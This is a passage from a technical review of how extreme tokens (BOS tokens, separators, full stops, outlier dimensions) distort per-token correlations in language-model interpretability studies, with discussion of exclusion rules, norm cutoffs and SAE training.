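BERT, a Google model from 2018, reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in hidden words. Its tokenizer puts a classification marker before the text and a separator at the end. For *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through BERT-base, whose coordinates 308 and 381 are outlier dimensions. At each layer, they calculated the Pearson correlation, across all tokens, between the size of these coordinates and the token's frequency in BERT's training data.

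Both coordinates had much higher correlations than random coordinates did. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for coordinate 381 and in the early layers for coordinate 308. The two markers are very frequent and appear at the edges of the text, so Puccetti and colleagues repeated the calculation without them. The overall trend didn't change, but the correlation for coordinate 381 stayed high until layer 9 only with the markers included.

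The markers are therefore not the main cause, but the frequency scale may also have extreme values. The description of the calculation mentions no logarithm. On a raw scale, "the", the comma and the full stop have far higher values than almost every other token, so the Pearson correlation would mostly reflect the difference between a few very common tokens and all the rest.

An experiment by Puccetti and colleagues provides better evidence that frequency matters. They trained three small BERT models from scratch, set the most damaging outlier dimension of each to zero, and measured accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

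| Training text | Accuracy | Without the outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Removing most of the separators made the model depend more on a single outlier dimension, while reducing the frequency of common tokens almost eliminated the dependence. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this last model was worse to begin with, which could explain part of its smaller drop in performance.

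The markers mattered more in a second analysis, which correlated the outlier coordinates with the average attention each token received. Including the markers strengthened this correlation, though it was still evident in the final layers without them. The difference between the two analyses is consistent with the mixture formula, in which a group of tokens inflates a correlation most when its values on both variables are far from those of other tokens. In two 2019 studies that Puccetti and colleagues cite, Clark and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT's attention often goes to the markers and to punctuation. The markers are therefore extreme in attention received, but they are less distinct in frequency because many ordinary tokens are also frequent.

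### A separator with half the usual norm

A special token can dominate a correlation without having an enormous value. In *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026) measured each token's importance by its norm at layer 8 of BERT, and kept the classification and separator markers in their tables. In one table, for the question "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the separator's norm is 9.6, while the words, the question mark and the classification marker have norms between 18.9 and 21.4.

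Because the other norms are so similar, the separator has a leverage of 0.96 in this ten-token sample, close to the maximum of 1. A correlation between norm and any other property of these tokens would mostly reflect the difference between the separator and the other nine tokens.

The study isn't strong evidence about BERT itself. The first table gives the question mark a norm of 19.8, but a second table gives it 10.9 for the same sentence and layer. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that meaningful content words have the largest norms, but "of" has a larger norm than "prime" or "minister" in the first table.

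### Outlier dimensions that predict frequent words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models that predict the next token. They sampled 50,000 fragments of Wikipedia text and gave each model the first 100 words of each fragment. They recorded the last layer's activations only at the final token, so their sample never included the first position. They also checked the last layer for massive activations, using An and colleagues' definition, and found none.

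They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median size across the fragments was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. They then set these coordinates to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the right token. They also counted how often the model predicted each vocabulary item, and calculated the Spearman correlation between these counts and the items' frequency in the corpus.

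| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, before and after removal | Spearman correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0%, 34.3% | 0.70, 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6%, 41.9% | 0.71, 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2%, 41.8% | 0.71, 0.58 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1%, 41.0% | 0.74, 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9%, 32.2% | 0.71, 0.52 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4%, 30.2% | 0.71, 0.70 |
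| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7%, 42.5% | 0.70, 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4%, 48.0% | 0.72, 0.71 |

In the first five models in the table, removing the outlier dimensions makes the model predict common words less often. The last three don't follow this pattern. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and was still right 4.7% of the time.

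The mechanism is fairly simple. A model scores each candidate token t with a sum over coordinates,

score(t) = Σᵢ cᵢ uₜᵢ

where c is the last-layer vector and uₜ is a fixed vector for the candidate. The model turns these scores into probabilities. Macocco and colleagues split the sum into outlier dimensions and all other coordinates. In Pythia 12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", and they add about as much when the model goes on to predict "States" instead. In those cases, the other 5,084 coordinates favour "States" strongly enough to outweigh them. An extra 5 points multiplies a token's odds against an unaffected rival by about 150.

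The outlier dimensions therefore act much like a constant preference for common words. A constant can't correlate with anything, so correlating activations with word frequency could easily miss this function. Macocco and colleagues correlated activations with the frequency of the predicted token and found correlations near zero for most ordinary dimensions, but clearly positive or negative ones for many outlier dimensions. The ablations are still much better evidence of what the outlier dimensions do.

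The two studies of outlier dimensions also use different measures of frequency. Puccetti and colleagues used the frequency of the token at the position where they measured the activation, whereas Macocco and colleagues used the frequency of the token the model predicted from that position. BERT seemed to predict frequent tokens more often after losing its outlier dimensions, whereas the newer models predicted them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the different definitions of an outlier dimension may explain this difference.

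Models can also favour common words without relying on outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, Pythia 12B predicted only 667 different tokens and predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often. It had one outlier dimension at that point, and removing that dimension did not affect accuracy.

### Frequency in the layers and in the weights

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, measured how unusual each token's vector is at every layer of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the token vectors from 1,000 sentences of the British National Corpus, then scored the tokens in new sentences by their negative log density. They call this score surprisal, but it measures how unusual the vector is, not how improbable the word is. It equals

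G = d²/2 + constant

where d is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean in units of the spread in each direction.

Across 5,000 sentences, rare tokens had higher scores. The Pearson correlation between score and log frequency was high in the lower layers and weaker in the upper ones, and in XLNet it eventually disappeared. Li and colleagues give the values only in a plot and don't say whether the sample included special tokens.

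If it did, the special tokens would have had unusually low scores, however far their vectors lay from the others. In the fitted sample, a token's leverage is (1 + d²)/n, and m identical vectors can each have a leverage of at most 1/m. If a share p of the vectors are identical, their d² is therefore at most

1/p − 1

The sentences average about 15 tokens, so with two markers added, the classification marker would be about one token in 17. At the input layer it has the same vector in every sentence, so at that frequency its d² could be at most about 16. The average d² over the fitted sample is 768, the number of coordinates.

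A similar limit applies to any very common word. In the lower layers, the vectors for "the" are nearly alike, so they cluster in one small region, make up a noticeable share of the sample, and get low scores. In the upper layers, the vectors vary more with context and the limit no longer matters. This could explain why the correlation fades, a question Li and colleagues leave open. The explanation is untested, but it means the correlation in the lower layers could come largely from how often each token appears in the fitted sample.

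*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) analysed the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model without sampling any text. Its sample was the 50,257 items in the model's vocabulary, with frequencies taken from a web corpus. The Spearman correlation between an item's frequency and the variance of its embedding was −0.63, so rarer tokens tend to have longer embeddings. The paper also calculated how strongly each first-layer attention head favours a token regardless of which token is attending to it. This preference correlated with frequency at −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1.

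This analysis counts each vocabulary item once, so a single special token has no noticeable effect on a rank correlation. Position can't confound the result either, because GPT-2 stores position in separate vectors. Kamoda and colleagues found that the vector for the first position has exceptionally high variance, so measuring running text would have mixed this effect with the frequency effect.

The drawback is that these correlations describe the vocabulary, which is mostly rare words, while a corpus consists largely of common ones. The relationship between frequency and embedding length also doesn't last long inside the model, because the first normalisation makes the embeddings almost equally long. However, the attention preferences still differ with frequency.

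### Dark signals and attention received

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) looks for a property of the residual stream that predicts how much attention a token receives in Llama 2. Some directions in the stream barely change the word scores that the unembedding matrix computes from the last layer's output. Cancedda calls the 5% with the least effect dark, and measures how large a token's dark part is relative to the rest of its vector.

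The sample contained 13,268 tokens from 405 English web texts. Cancedda left out the BOS token, the last four tokens of each text and the first four layers, then singled out tokens that received consistently high attention from later tokens. In the 13B model, these made up 3% of the combinations of token and layer (12,236 of 404,748). From about layer 13, their dark part was considerably larger than average.

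Cancedda compares group averages and describes the result as a positive correlation between attention received and dark signals. The comparison supports Cancedda's main suggestion, that these tokens act as additional attention sinks. But group averages can differ even if the two variables are unrelated within each group, so the comparison can't show that, among the other 97% of tokens, those with larger dark parts receive more attention.

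Position could also contribute to the difference, because a fixed threshold favours early tokens. Early tokens receive attention from positions that have fewer tokens to attend to. The texts average 33 tokens. At that length, if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the token at position 5 would receive an average of 6.1% of each later token's attention, and the token at position 28 would receive 3.2%.

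Cancedda's interventions are stronger evidence, but they concern the BOS token, which the comparison left out. Removing the dark part of the BOS vector alone seriously harmed predictions, while swapping the dark parts of all other tokens with those from different texts did not cause the same characteristic damage. Dark signals are clearly important for the main attention sink, but the evidence for their role in the additional sinks is the group comparison and those sinks' similarity to the BOS token.

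### Reading times predicted from attention

Some researchers suspect that shifts in a model's attention resemble the work readers do when they connect a word to earlier ones. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, tested this using the last layer of GPT-2 Small. One of their measures is the entropy of attention over earlier tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

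Eᵢ = −Σⱼ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ / log₂(i − 1)

Here j runs over the i − 1 earlier tokens, and the attention weights aⱼ are rescaled to sum to one. Another measure adds up the changes in attention weights from one token to the next.

The first token can distort attention entropy even when the data include no reading time for it, because every later token can attend to it. Suppose a token has 500 predecessors and puts 80% of its attention on the first, with the rest spread evenly over the others. Its normalized entropy (entropy divided by its maximum, log 500) is 0.28. If the first token's share falls to 60%, the normalized entropy rises to 0.51, although the remaining attention is still spread evenly.

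Oh and Schuler multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head copies from that token, a method Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020. They don't report excluding the first position, but heads copy very short vectors from special tokens, so these tokens count for less. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement in GPT-2 Medium in which the BOS token's vector was 19.4 times shorter than average. With that ratio, if the BOS token's share of attention is 80%, it shrinks to 17%, and a 60% share shrinks to 7%. The entropies in the example become 0.90 and 0.97, so the first token still has some influence, but much less.

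The weighting made little difference to most measures, and the weighted and unweighted versions generally had correlations above 0.85. This suggests that the first token doesn't dominate these measures in GPT-2's last layer, where extreme values have usually faded. The exception was a measure that also depends on how far attention moves, for which the correlations were 0.74 and 0.72 in the two datasets. An attention sink at the start of a long text would affect that measure most.

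The human data came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and 10 people who read newspaper editorials while a camera tracked their eyes. In the story data, an increase of one standard deviation in the weighted entropy predicted reading times that were 6.87 milliseconds longer, compared with 2.56 for surprisal. In the eye-tracking data, the entropy had no significant effect, and the change in attention predicted an extra 1.05 milliseconds, compared with 3.81 for surprisal.

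These estimates account for word length, position in the sentence, frequency and GPT-2 surprisal, so none of these is likely to explain the whole effect. But GPT-2 splits many long or rare words into several tokens, and Oh and Schuler add up the attention measures of a word's tokens, so words with more tokens tend to get higher values. People also read such words slowly. The regression doesn't include the number of tokens per word, and this number could explain part of the effect and part of the correlation of about 0.5 between the attention measures and word rarity.

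### High-probability words without special tokens

The same statistical problem can arise when every item is an ordinary word. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared model predictions with people's completions of 3,085 unfinished sentences. An answer's cloze probability is the share of people who give it. For the last layer of Pythia 160M, human and model probabilities had a Pearson correlation of 0.425 and a Spearman correlation of 0.452. Agreement was better among answers with higher cloze probabilities, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that these answers primarily drive the correlation.

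The dataset has about 52,000 different answers, or 17 per sentence, so the average cloze probability can't be higher than about 6%. An answer that 80% of people gave lies far above almost all the others, so it has high leverage. As a made-up example, suppose 5% of answers are 20 standard deviations above the rest on the human scale and two standard deviations above the rest on the model's scale. The mixture formula gives a Pearson correlation of 0.39 even if human and model probabilities are unrelated for the other 95%.

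But a small group of very predictable answers probably doesn't explain all of the agreement. The real Spearman correlation is slightly higher than the Pearson correlation, whereas in the made-up example it would be only 0.12. Human data are also least precise for rare answers. If only one or two people gave an answer, its cloze probability hardly distinguishes it from other rare answers, so even a good model should show a weak correlation in the lower half. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues mention this possibility.

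High-probability answers also differ from a BOS token because they belong to the scale under study. Deleting them would remove the sentences on which people agree most and change the question being studied.

### Word boundaries and the surprisal value

Incorrect surprisal values can also make a correlation misleading. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) describes an error that occurs when researchers combine token probabilities into word probabilities. In most models, the space between two words is part of the token that starts the second word. The probability of "mat" therefore doesn't include the probability that the word ends there.

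GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so by the usual calculation

P(matron) = P(mat) × P(ron | mat)

and "matron" can never be more probable than "mat", even after "I was a". The probabilities of all words can also add up to more than one. If the model is certain to produce "mat" and then certain to produce "ron", the calculation gives both words a probability of 1.

The correction moves the probability of each space to the word before it. Let B be the negative log probability that the next token starts a new word. The corrected surprisal is then

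corrected surprisal = usual surprisal + B after the word − B before the word

Each B moves from one word to the one before it, so the total surprisal of a text hardly changes. The shift is largest where the model assigns a high probability to punctuation that doesn't appear. If it gives a new word only a 10% chance after "room" because a comma is much more likely, 2.3 nats of surprisal move from the next word to "room".

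This matters for garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation that a later word rules out, often because a comma is missing. Oh and Schuler compared predictions for such sentences with and without the correction. The correction lowered the predicted slowdown at the two words after the critical word, significantly in all but one comparison. Earlier studies had found that surprisal underestimates the slowdown in human readers, so the correction makes the mismatch worse.

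The correction also made surprisal from Pythia models a worse predictor of ordinary reading times. Pimentel and Meister, who proposed the same correction in 2024, found small improvements on the same two datasets. Oh and Schuler suspect different regression methods explain the disagreement. A mathematically correct change can still weaken a correlation, since the old value might have predicted reading times partly by including the model's prediction of punctuation.

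This problem appears when an analyst averages activations over a word and compares the average with the word's surprisal. An analysis of single tokens doesn't have it, because token probabilities are already correct.

### Surprisal and uncertainty before the word

The surprisal of the next token raises a more basic problem, because the vector before that token can reflect only how predictable the next token is, not which token follows. The quantity that matches this vector is the contextual entropy, the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

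In *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Small to calculate each word's surprisal and the entropy just before it, then tested both as predictors of human reading time in four datasets, along with word length and frequency. Entropy helped predict reading times in three of the four datasets, and in two it was a better predictor than surprisal. So part of a correlation between surprisal and reading time may reflect readers' uncertainty before they reached the word.

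Any real relationship between the norm and the next token's surprisal, such as the one Llama's norm seemed to show, would have to come from the model's uncertainty about that token. Correlating the norm with entropy instead would remove the random variation in which word actually follows, but not the BOS problem, because uncertainty is also high before the first word.

### What the studies can rule out

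The table covers the studies that correlate or compare a per-token measure with a property of the text or with human responses.

| Study | Special tokens in the sample | Could extreme tokens explain the result? | Could a shared cause explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puccetti and colleagues, frequency | tested with and without | not the markers; possibly very common tokens | less likely after the training experiment |
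| Macocco and colleagues | no first positions | no | unlikely in the five models where ablation changed the predictions |
| Li and colleagues | not stated | unclear | yes, the make-up of the fitted sample |
| Kamoda and colleagues | no running text | no | not position; other properties of rare tokens remain possible |
| Cancedda | BOS left out, other sinks kept | yes, the result concerns such tokens | yes, position |
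| Oh and Schuler, attention | first token still affects the measure | only partly, given the weighted results | yes, the number of tokens per word |
| Buxó-Lugo and colleagues | none among the answers | partly, through high-probability answers | yes, including word frequency |

Macocco et al. and Kamoda et al. avoided extreme tokens through their choice of sample, so they did not have to identify them. Measuring one late position per text takes a lot of computation per data point, and the sampled token can still be a full stop with extreme values in an earlier layer. But this method excludes the first position in every model, whether or not the tokenizer adds a BOS token.

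## Rules for excluding tokens

Most studies measure every position in a text, so they need a rule for which tokens to exclude. Common rules exclude tokens based on their identity, position or activation size. These rules give nearly the same sample when a model's only extreme token is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, but in other models a standard rule can leave every extreme token in the data.

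### Special tokens, padding and separators

The simplest rule drops the markers that the tokenizer adds. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large set of SAEs that Google released for Gemma 2, excludes activations from BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. This suits Gemma 2, where Owen and colleagues found massive activations only when a BOS token was present. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up release for Gemma 3, largely kept the same training method and masked the same three kinds of token when calculating scores. Delisle and Tan list Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, as following the same convention.

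The rule seems to work less well for Gemma 3. Delisle and Tan tested the released SAEs without the special tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error outside PC1 was only 2% to 6% higher than the total error, but in two layers of Gemma 3 1B it was more than twice the total error. By the formula for FVU, a ratio of 2 means PC1 still accounts for half of the variance. The cause could be extreme values on content words, which Owen and colleagues found in larger Gemma 3 models, or an outlier dimension, which no rule for dropping tokens would remove.

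It isn't always clear what counts as a special token. Chat models, for example, also use markers that open and close each speaker's turn. McDougall and colleagues adapted some of their SAEs to chat data, but they list only padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens as masked, so the turn markers may not have been masked.

GPT-2 has a single token that marks the start and end of a text, and many analysts also use it for padding. Excluding every copy of that token removes any real document boundaries along with the padding. It is safer to identify padding from the attention mask, which records the positions that the model should ignore.

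Document separators appear when an analyst packs several documents into one long input. Delisle and Tan tested the effect of excluding them with Pythia 160M, using inputs of 2,049 tokens. Their sample of 100,000 tokens contained 22 separators. Excluding these lowered the ratio of variance along PC1 to all other variance by about 6%. That is a large change for 0.02% of the tokens, so the separators probably have extreme values, but there were too few to change the overall result much.

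### First positions, sentence edges and punctuation

Dropping the first position removes the extreme token in GPT-2 even without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, but it leaves in extreme tokens that appear later in the text, such as the first full stop in Llama 2 7B.

Some analysts drop several positions or keep only a short window. The 2023 post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* found that norms at BOS and padding positions changed irregularly from layer to layer in some models. In one control experiment, it therefore sampled vectors only from positions 1 to 6, which come after the BOS and, in the prompts used, before any padding. A window like this is easy to apply, but it keeps only words with very little context. Dropping the first four positions instead removes the words that are hardest to predict. This discards 3% of a 128-token text but more than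 a quarter of a 15-token sentence.

Reading-time studies often drop the first and last word of every sentence. Oh and Schuler did this in their study of attention and reading times, and also dropped reading times below 100 or above 3,000 milliseconds in the story data. Researchers adopted such rules because readers tend to slow down at the end of a sentence. The rules also happen to remove many extreme tokens, because the first position usually starts a sentence and most full stops end one. They don't remove commas or words such as "and" and "of", which can have massive activations in Mistral 7B.

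Excluding all punctuation would remove the commas that have extreme values, but it would discard roughly a tenth of English text, and most of that punctuation has ordinary values in most models. It would also remove the positions from which the model predicts the first word of each sentence, which are some of the most informative in an analysis of next-token surprisal.

### What common libraries do by default

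Which tokens an analyst needs to exclude can depend on the software. TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading activations out of language models, puts a BOS token in front of the text by default, even for models trained without one, according to the notes in its source file *HookedTransformer.py* (2026). The stated reason is that attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state. The returned activations include this position, so the analyst has to drop it.

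GPT-2's own tokenizer normally adds no BOS token, but TransformerLens adds one by default. This moves the extreme norm from the first word to the BOS, so an analysis of next-token surprisal pairs that norm with the surprisal of the first word, as in Llama, instead of the second. Two analysts could therefore get different correlations from the same model and text if they use different libraries. According to the notes, analysts who tokenize a fragment of a longer prompt should turn the default off, because the extra token shifts every position by one.

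*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to the SAE-training library SAELens, includes a sample GPT-2 setup that cuts text into 128-token inputs, with a BOS at the start of each and an end-of-sequence marker between documents. The main options it describes do not include one for leaving these tokens out of training, though the full configuration has more settings than the guide covers. It is therefore safer to check the saved configuration of an SAE trained this way than to assume it follows the Gemma Scope convention.

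### Cutoffs based on the norm

With a norm cutoff, the analyst drops every token whose norm exceeds some multiple of the layer's median norm. This doesn't require a list of suspicious tokens.

The median is a better reference than the mean and standard deviation, which the extreme tokens themselves inflate. Suppose one token in a text of 128 lies 100 ordinary standard deviations above the average, and another lies 20 above it. The first token raises the overall standard deviation so much that the common cutoff of three standard deviations above the mean falls at about 28, and the second token stays in. If a share p of the tokens have the same very large value, they can be at most

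√[(1 − p)/p]

standard deviations above the overall mean. This equals 3 when p is one in ten, so in a corpus of very short sentences the three-standard-deviation rule might drop nothing at all. The median hardly moves in either case.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the developers of the Qwen models, uses a norm rule that filters out activations with extremely large norms during training. These activations occur mostly in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially at the first token. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't give the cutoff, so nobody can reproduce the sample exactly. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3 8B. The last column of the table gives the error of the released SAE that uses 50 features per token.

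| Layer | Cutoff, in medians | Tokens removed | PC1's share of variance | Total variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | 0% | 99.7% | 102% |
| 7 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.80% | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 18 | none | 0% | 99.1% | 22.5% |
| 18 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.82% | 2.5% | 32.9% |
| 30 | none | 0% | 75.0% | 7.4% |
| 30 | 5 | 0.82% | 7.9% | 28.4% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.82% | 8.0% | 28.3% |
| 30 | 20 | 0.00% | 74.9% | 7.4% |

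In layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs give identical results, so there seem to be no tokens between 5 and 20 times the median, and any cutoff in that range would work. In layer 30, a cutoff of 20 removes essentially no tokens, although the extreme tokens still dominate the variance. Estimating from PC1's share of the variance, the extreme tokens in layer 7 are about 210 times as far from the ordinary tokens as an ordinary token typically is from the mean of the ordinary tokens. In layer 30, they are only about 19 times as far. A paper that applied a cutoff of 20 to every layer could therefore report a sudden change near the end of the model when the exclusion rule had caused it.

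The sample used 128-token inputs, so the first token of each input should make up 0.78% of it. The cutoffs removed 0.80% to 0.82%, which suggests that nearly all the extreme tokens in Qwen3 8B come first in their input and that dropping only first tokens would have worked about as well. Dropping first tokens doesn't work in Qwen 2.5 7B, so two generations of the same model family can need different rules.

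Another possible cutoff comes from the definition of a massive activation, which must be at least 1,000 times the size of the median coordinate. If the ordinary coordinates are roughly normally distributed, their median size is 0.67 standard deviations and an ordinary vector's norm is √d standard deviations, where d is the number of coordinates. A token with a massive activation then has a norm at least about 670/√d times the ordinary norm. That is 10 times for a model with 4,096 coordinates and 24 times for GPT-2, which has 768. A cutoff of 5 times the ordinary norm can therefore catch tokens that don't meet the definition but still have a lot of leverage.

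### Training an SAE without the extreme tokens

Leaving extreme tokens out of an SAE's training data hurts its performance if it later has to process them. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on four models after removing tokens whose norm, measured from the mean, exceeded ten times the median, and compared them with standard SAEs trained on all tokens. The loss columns give the model's prediction error, in nats, when the SAE's output replaces the original activations.

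| Model | Training | Unexplained, all tokens | Unexplained, below cutoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | standard | 0.43% | 9.4% | 4.11 |
| GPT-2 | filtered | 353% | 9.3% | 5.32 |
| Pythia 1.4B | standard | 0.91% | 12.9% | 3.20 |
| Pythia 1.4B | filtered | 8.0% | 12.8% | 3.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | standard | 0.04% | 1.4% | 2.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | filtered | 31.5% | 1.7% | 2.87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | standard | 4.4% | 17.4% | 3.04 |
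| Gemma 2 2B | filtered | 644% | 17.2% | 3.77 |

In GPT-2, the filtered SAE does slightly better than the standard SAE on ordinary tokens, but its FVU on all tokens is 3.53, compared with 0.004 for the standard one. An FVU above 1 means the SAE does worse than one that always outputs the average vector. The filtered SAE was not trained on any vector as long as the first token's, so its features don't combine to reconstruct one. Inserting it into the model therefore replaces a vector the model depends on with a poor reconstruction, which raises the loss by 1.2 nats.

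Both scores for GPT-2 are correct, but they measure different things. The filtered SAE is reasonable for studying ordinary tokens, provided the extreme tokens keep their original vectors when the SAE runs inside the model. The same applies to the Qwen-Scope SAE for layer 7, whose error on all tokens is 102%.

Filtering can hurt results even for ordinary tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised their unexplained variance from 1.35% to 1.67%, while PC1 bypass, which keeps every token but handles the extreme direction separately, lowered it to 1.15%. It isn't clear why filtering does worse in this model.

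OpenAI trained its SAEs for GPT-2 on token vectors scaled to the same norm, which avoids the need to exclude tokens. The extreme tokens stay in the sample but lose their extra weight. When Delisle and Tan scored one of these SAEs on the scaled vectors, the error outside PC1 was only 3% larger than the total error, compared with 10.9 times as large on the original vectors. Scaling doesn't work for studying the norm itself, because it removes the differences in norm between tokens.

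### What a cutoff can do to a real relationship

After an exclusion, a correlation describes only the tokens that remain. Dropping the BOS token loses little, since it isn't text. But if the analyst drops all full stops, the result no longer covers the ends of sentences, so a claim about "tokens in English text" is too broad.

A norm cutoff can also weaken the correlation among ordinary tokens by narrowing their range of norms. Suppose norm and surprisal have a correlation of 0.5 among ordinary tokens and follow a bivariate normal distribution. Dropping every token more than two standard deviations above the mean norm lowers the correlation to 0.48, and dropping those more than one standard deviation above it lowers the correlation to 0.42. A cutoff in the empty gap between ordinary and extreme tokens avoids this because it drops no ordinary tokens.

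How a norm cutoff affects a fitted line depends on which variable the analyst is predicting. If the analyst predicts surprisal from the norm and the relationship is linear, the cutoff leaves the expected slope unchanged. If the analyst predicts the norm from surprisal, the cutoff removes tokens by their outcome. This removes more of the high-surprisal tokens, which tend to have larger norms, and makes the slope too shallow.

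### Choosing a rule after seeing the result

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem in experiments that compare groups. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must Be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, compared two common practices, searching for outliers in all the data together and searching separately within each experimental condition. In simulations and a reanalysis of existing data, searching within conditions produced false-positive rates of up to 43% in tests meant to have a rate of 5%.

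If an exclusion rule sets a separate cutoff for each group, it depends on the difference being tested. When one group has a lower average by chance, a high value can be removed from that group as an outlier while the same value stays in the other group, which widens the gap. André concluded that an exclusion rule should not use any information about the hypothesis, such as which group a data point belongs to.

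Karch (2023) replied in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* that removing outliers can be invalid even when it is done blind. If the groups really differ, removing outliers from the combined data usually biases the estimated difference and makes its confidence interval invalid. False positives can also increase when the groups have unequal variances and the data aren't normally distributed. Karch concluded that researchers shouldn't remove a data point only because it is an outlier, whichever procedure identified it.

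Both arguments also apply to per-token analyses. Dropping the tokens furthest from the fitted line between norm and surprisal would break André's rule, as would calculating separate norm cutoffs for surprising and unsurprising words. A cutoff based on all the norms at a layer satisfies the rule because it doesn't depend on surprisal. Karch's objection still applies if that cutoff is tight, for the reason about slopes given above.

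Karch's objection is weaker for the BOS token because, besides its size, it isn't a word and its vector is nearly the same in every text. A full stop with massive activations is a harder case because it is real text. The best reason to exclude it is evidence that its norm is also nearly constant in that model, which an analyst can check by comparing the norm across texts.

Being free to choose between exclusion rules can increase false positives even when each rule is blind. Suppose that norm and surprisal are unrelated, that special tokens have typical surprisals, and that one token in 128 is special, with a norm 100 standard deviations above the mean of the other tokens. The correlation for all tokens then depends almost entirely on the special tokens, while the correlation without them depends on the rest. Across repeated samples, the two test statistics have a correlation of only √(1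 − w), or 0.11, where w is the special tokens' share of the variance of the norm, so the tests are nearly independent. An analyst who runs both at the 5% level and reports whichever is significant has a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

If each text also has an equally extreme full stop, the analyst can keep both extreme tokens, drop only the BOS token, or drop both. Picking the best of the three results raises the false-positive rate to about 13%. But choosing between cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 in layer 7 of Qwen3 8B would make no difference, because all three cutoffs give the same sample.

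### A model with no BOS and an extreme full stop

Suppose an analyst runs Mistral 7B without a BOS token on the eight-token input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and only the first full stop has extreme values, as Oh and colleagues found on a short example. The usual rules for excluding tokens give very different samples.

| Rule | Tokens dropped | Is the extreme token gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop special tokens | none | no |
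| Drop the first position | "Summer" | no |
| Drop norms above ten times the median | first full stop | yes |
| Drop punctuation | both full stops | yes |
| Drop the first and last word of each sentence, with its punctuation | everything except "is" and "is" | yes |

Now suppose the analyst uses texts of 128 tokens, each with one such full stop, and pairs each token's norm with the surprisal of the next token. The two are unrelated among ordinary tokens. The word after a full stop starts a new sentence, so its surprisal might be 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the full stops have norms 100 standard deviations above average, they produce a correlation of 0.13.

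Dropping special tokens leaves the correlation at exactly 0.13, because the input contains none. Dropping the first position leaves it at about 0.13. The analyst could truthfully write that the result "was robust to excluding special tokens and first positions", and most readers would take this as evidence against an artefact.

A norm cutoff is the best choice for this model. The analyst can sort the norms at the layer being analysed, look for a gap and set the cutoff inside it before calculating any correlation with surprisal. The analyst then lists the dropped tokens. If they are all first full stops, they are the known sinks. If many are content words, or if there is no clear gap, the cutoff may be removing tokens whose norms are high but ordinary, and the analyst should be much less confident in the result.

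### What a paper should report

One sentence in the methods section is often enough to state the rule. For its Gemma 2 2B data, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports tokenizing each document separately with a BOS, cutting it to 1,024 tokens, and excluding BOS and padding positions. A reader who knows that the extreme values in this model occur at the BOS can tell that the rule is suitable.

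For a norm rule, the paper also needs to give the cutoff and the layer where it applies. Input length matters too, because it determines what share of tokens are in the first position. When Delisle and Tan kept all tokens, the total error of the same SAE for Pythia 160M was 2.4% with 128-token inputs and 11.9% with 2,049-token inputs. The error outside PC1 changed much less, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

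Reporting the number of excluded tokens shows whether the rule removed any, and reporting the result with and without them shows how much the exclusion changed it. For example, a hypothetical study of 100,000 tokens in 128-token texts could report: "At layer 16 we excluded 819 tokens with norms above ten times the median. Of these, 781 were the first token in their text and 38 were newlines. The correlation between norm and next-token surprisal was 0.25 with these tokens and 0.02 without them."

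## Ranks, bins and other robustness checks

An exclusion rule can miss extreme tokens, and it doesn't account for causes that two measurements share, such as word frequency. Researchers therefore also replace values with ranks, plot averages over bins, control for position or resample the data, though none of these checks catches every error.

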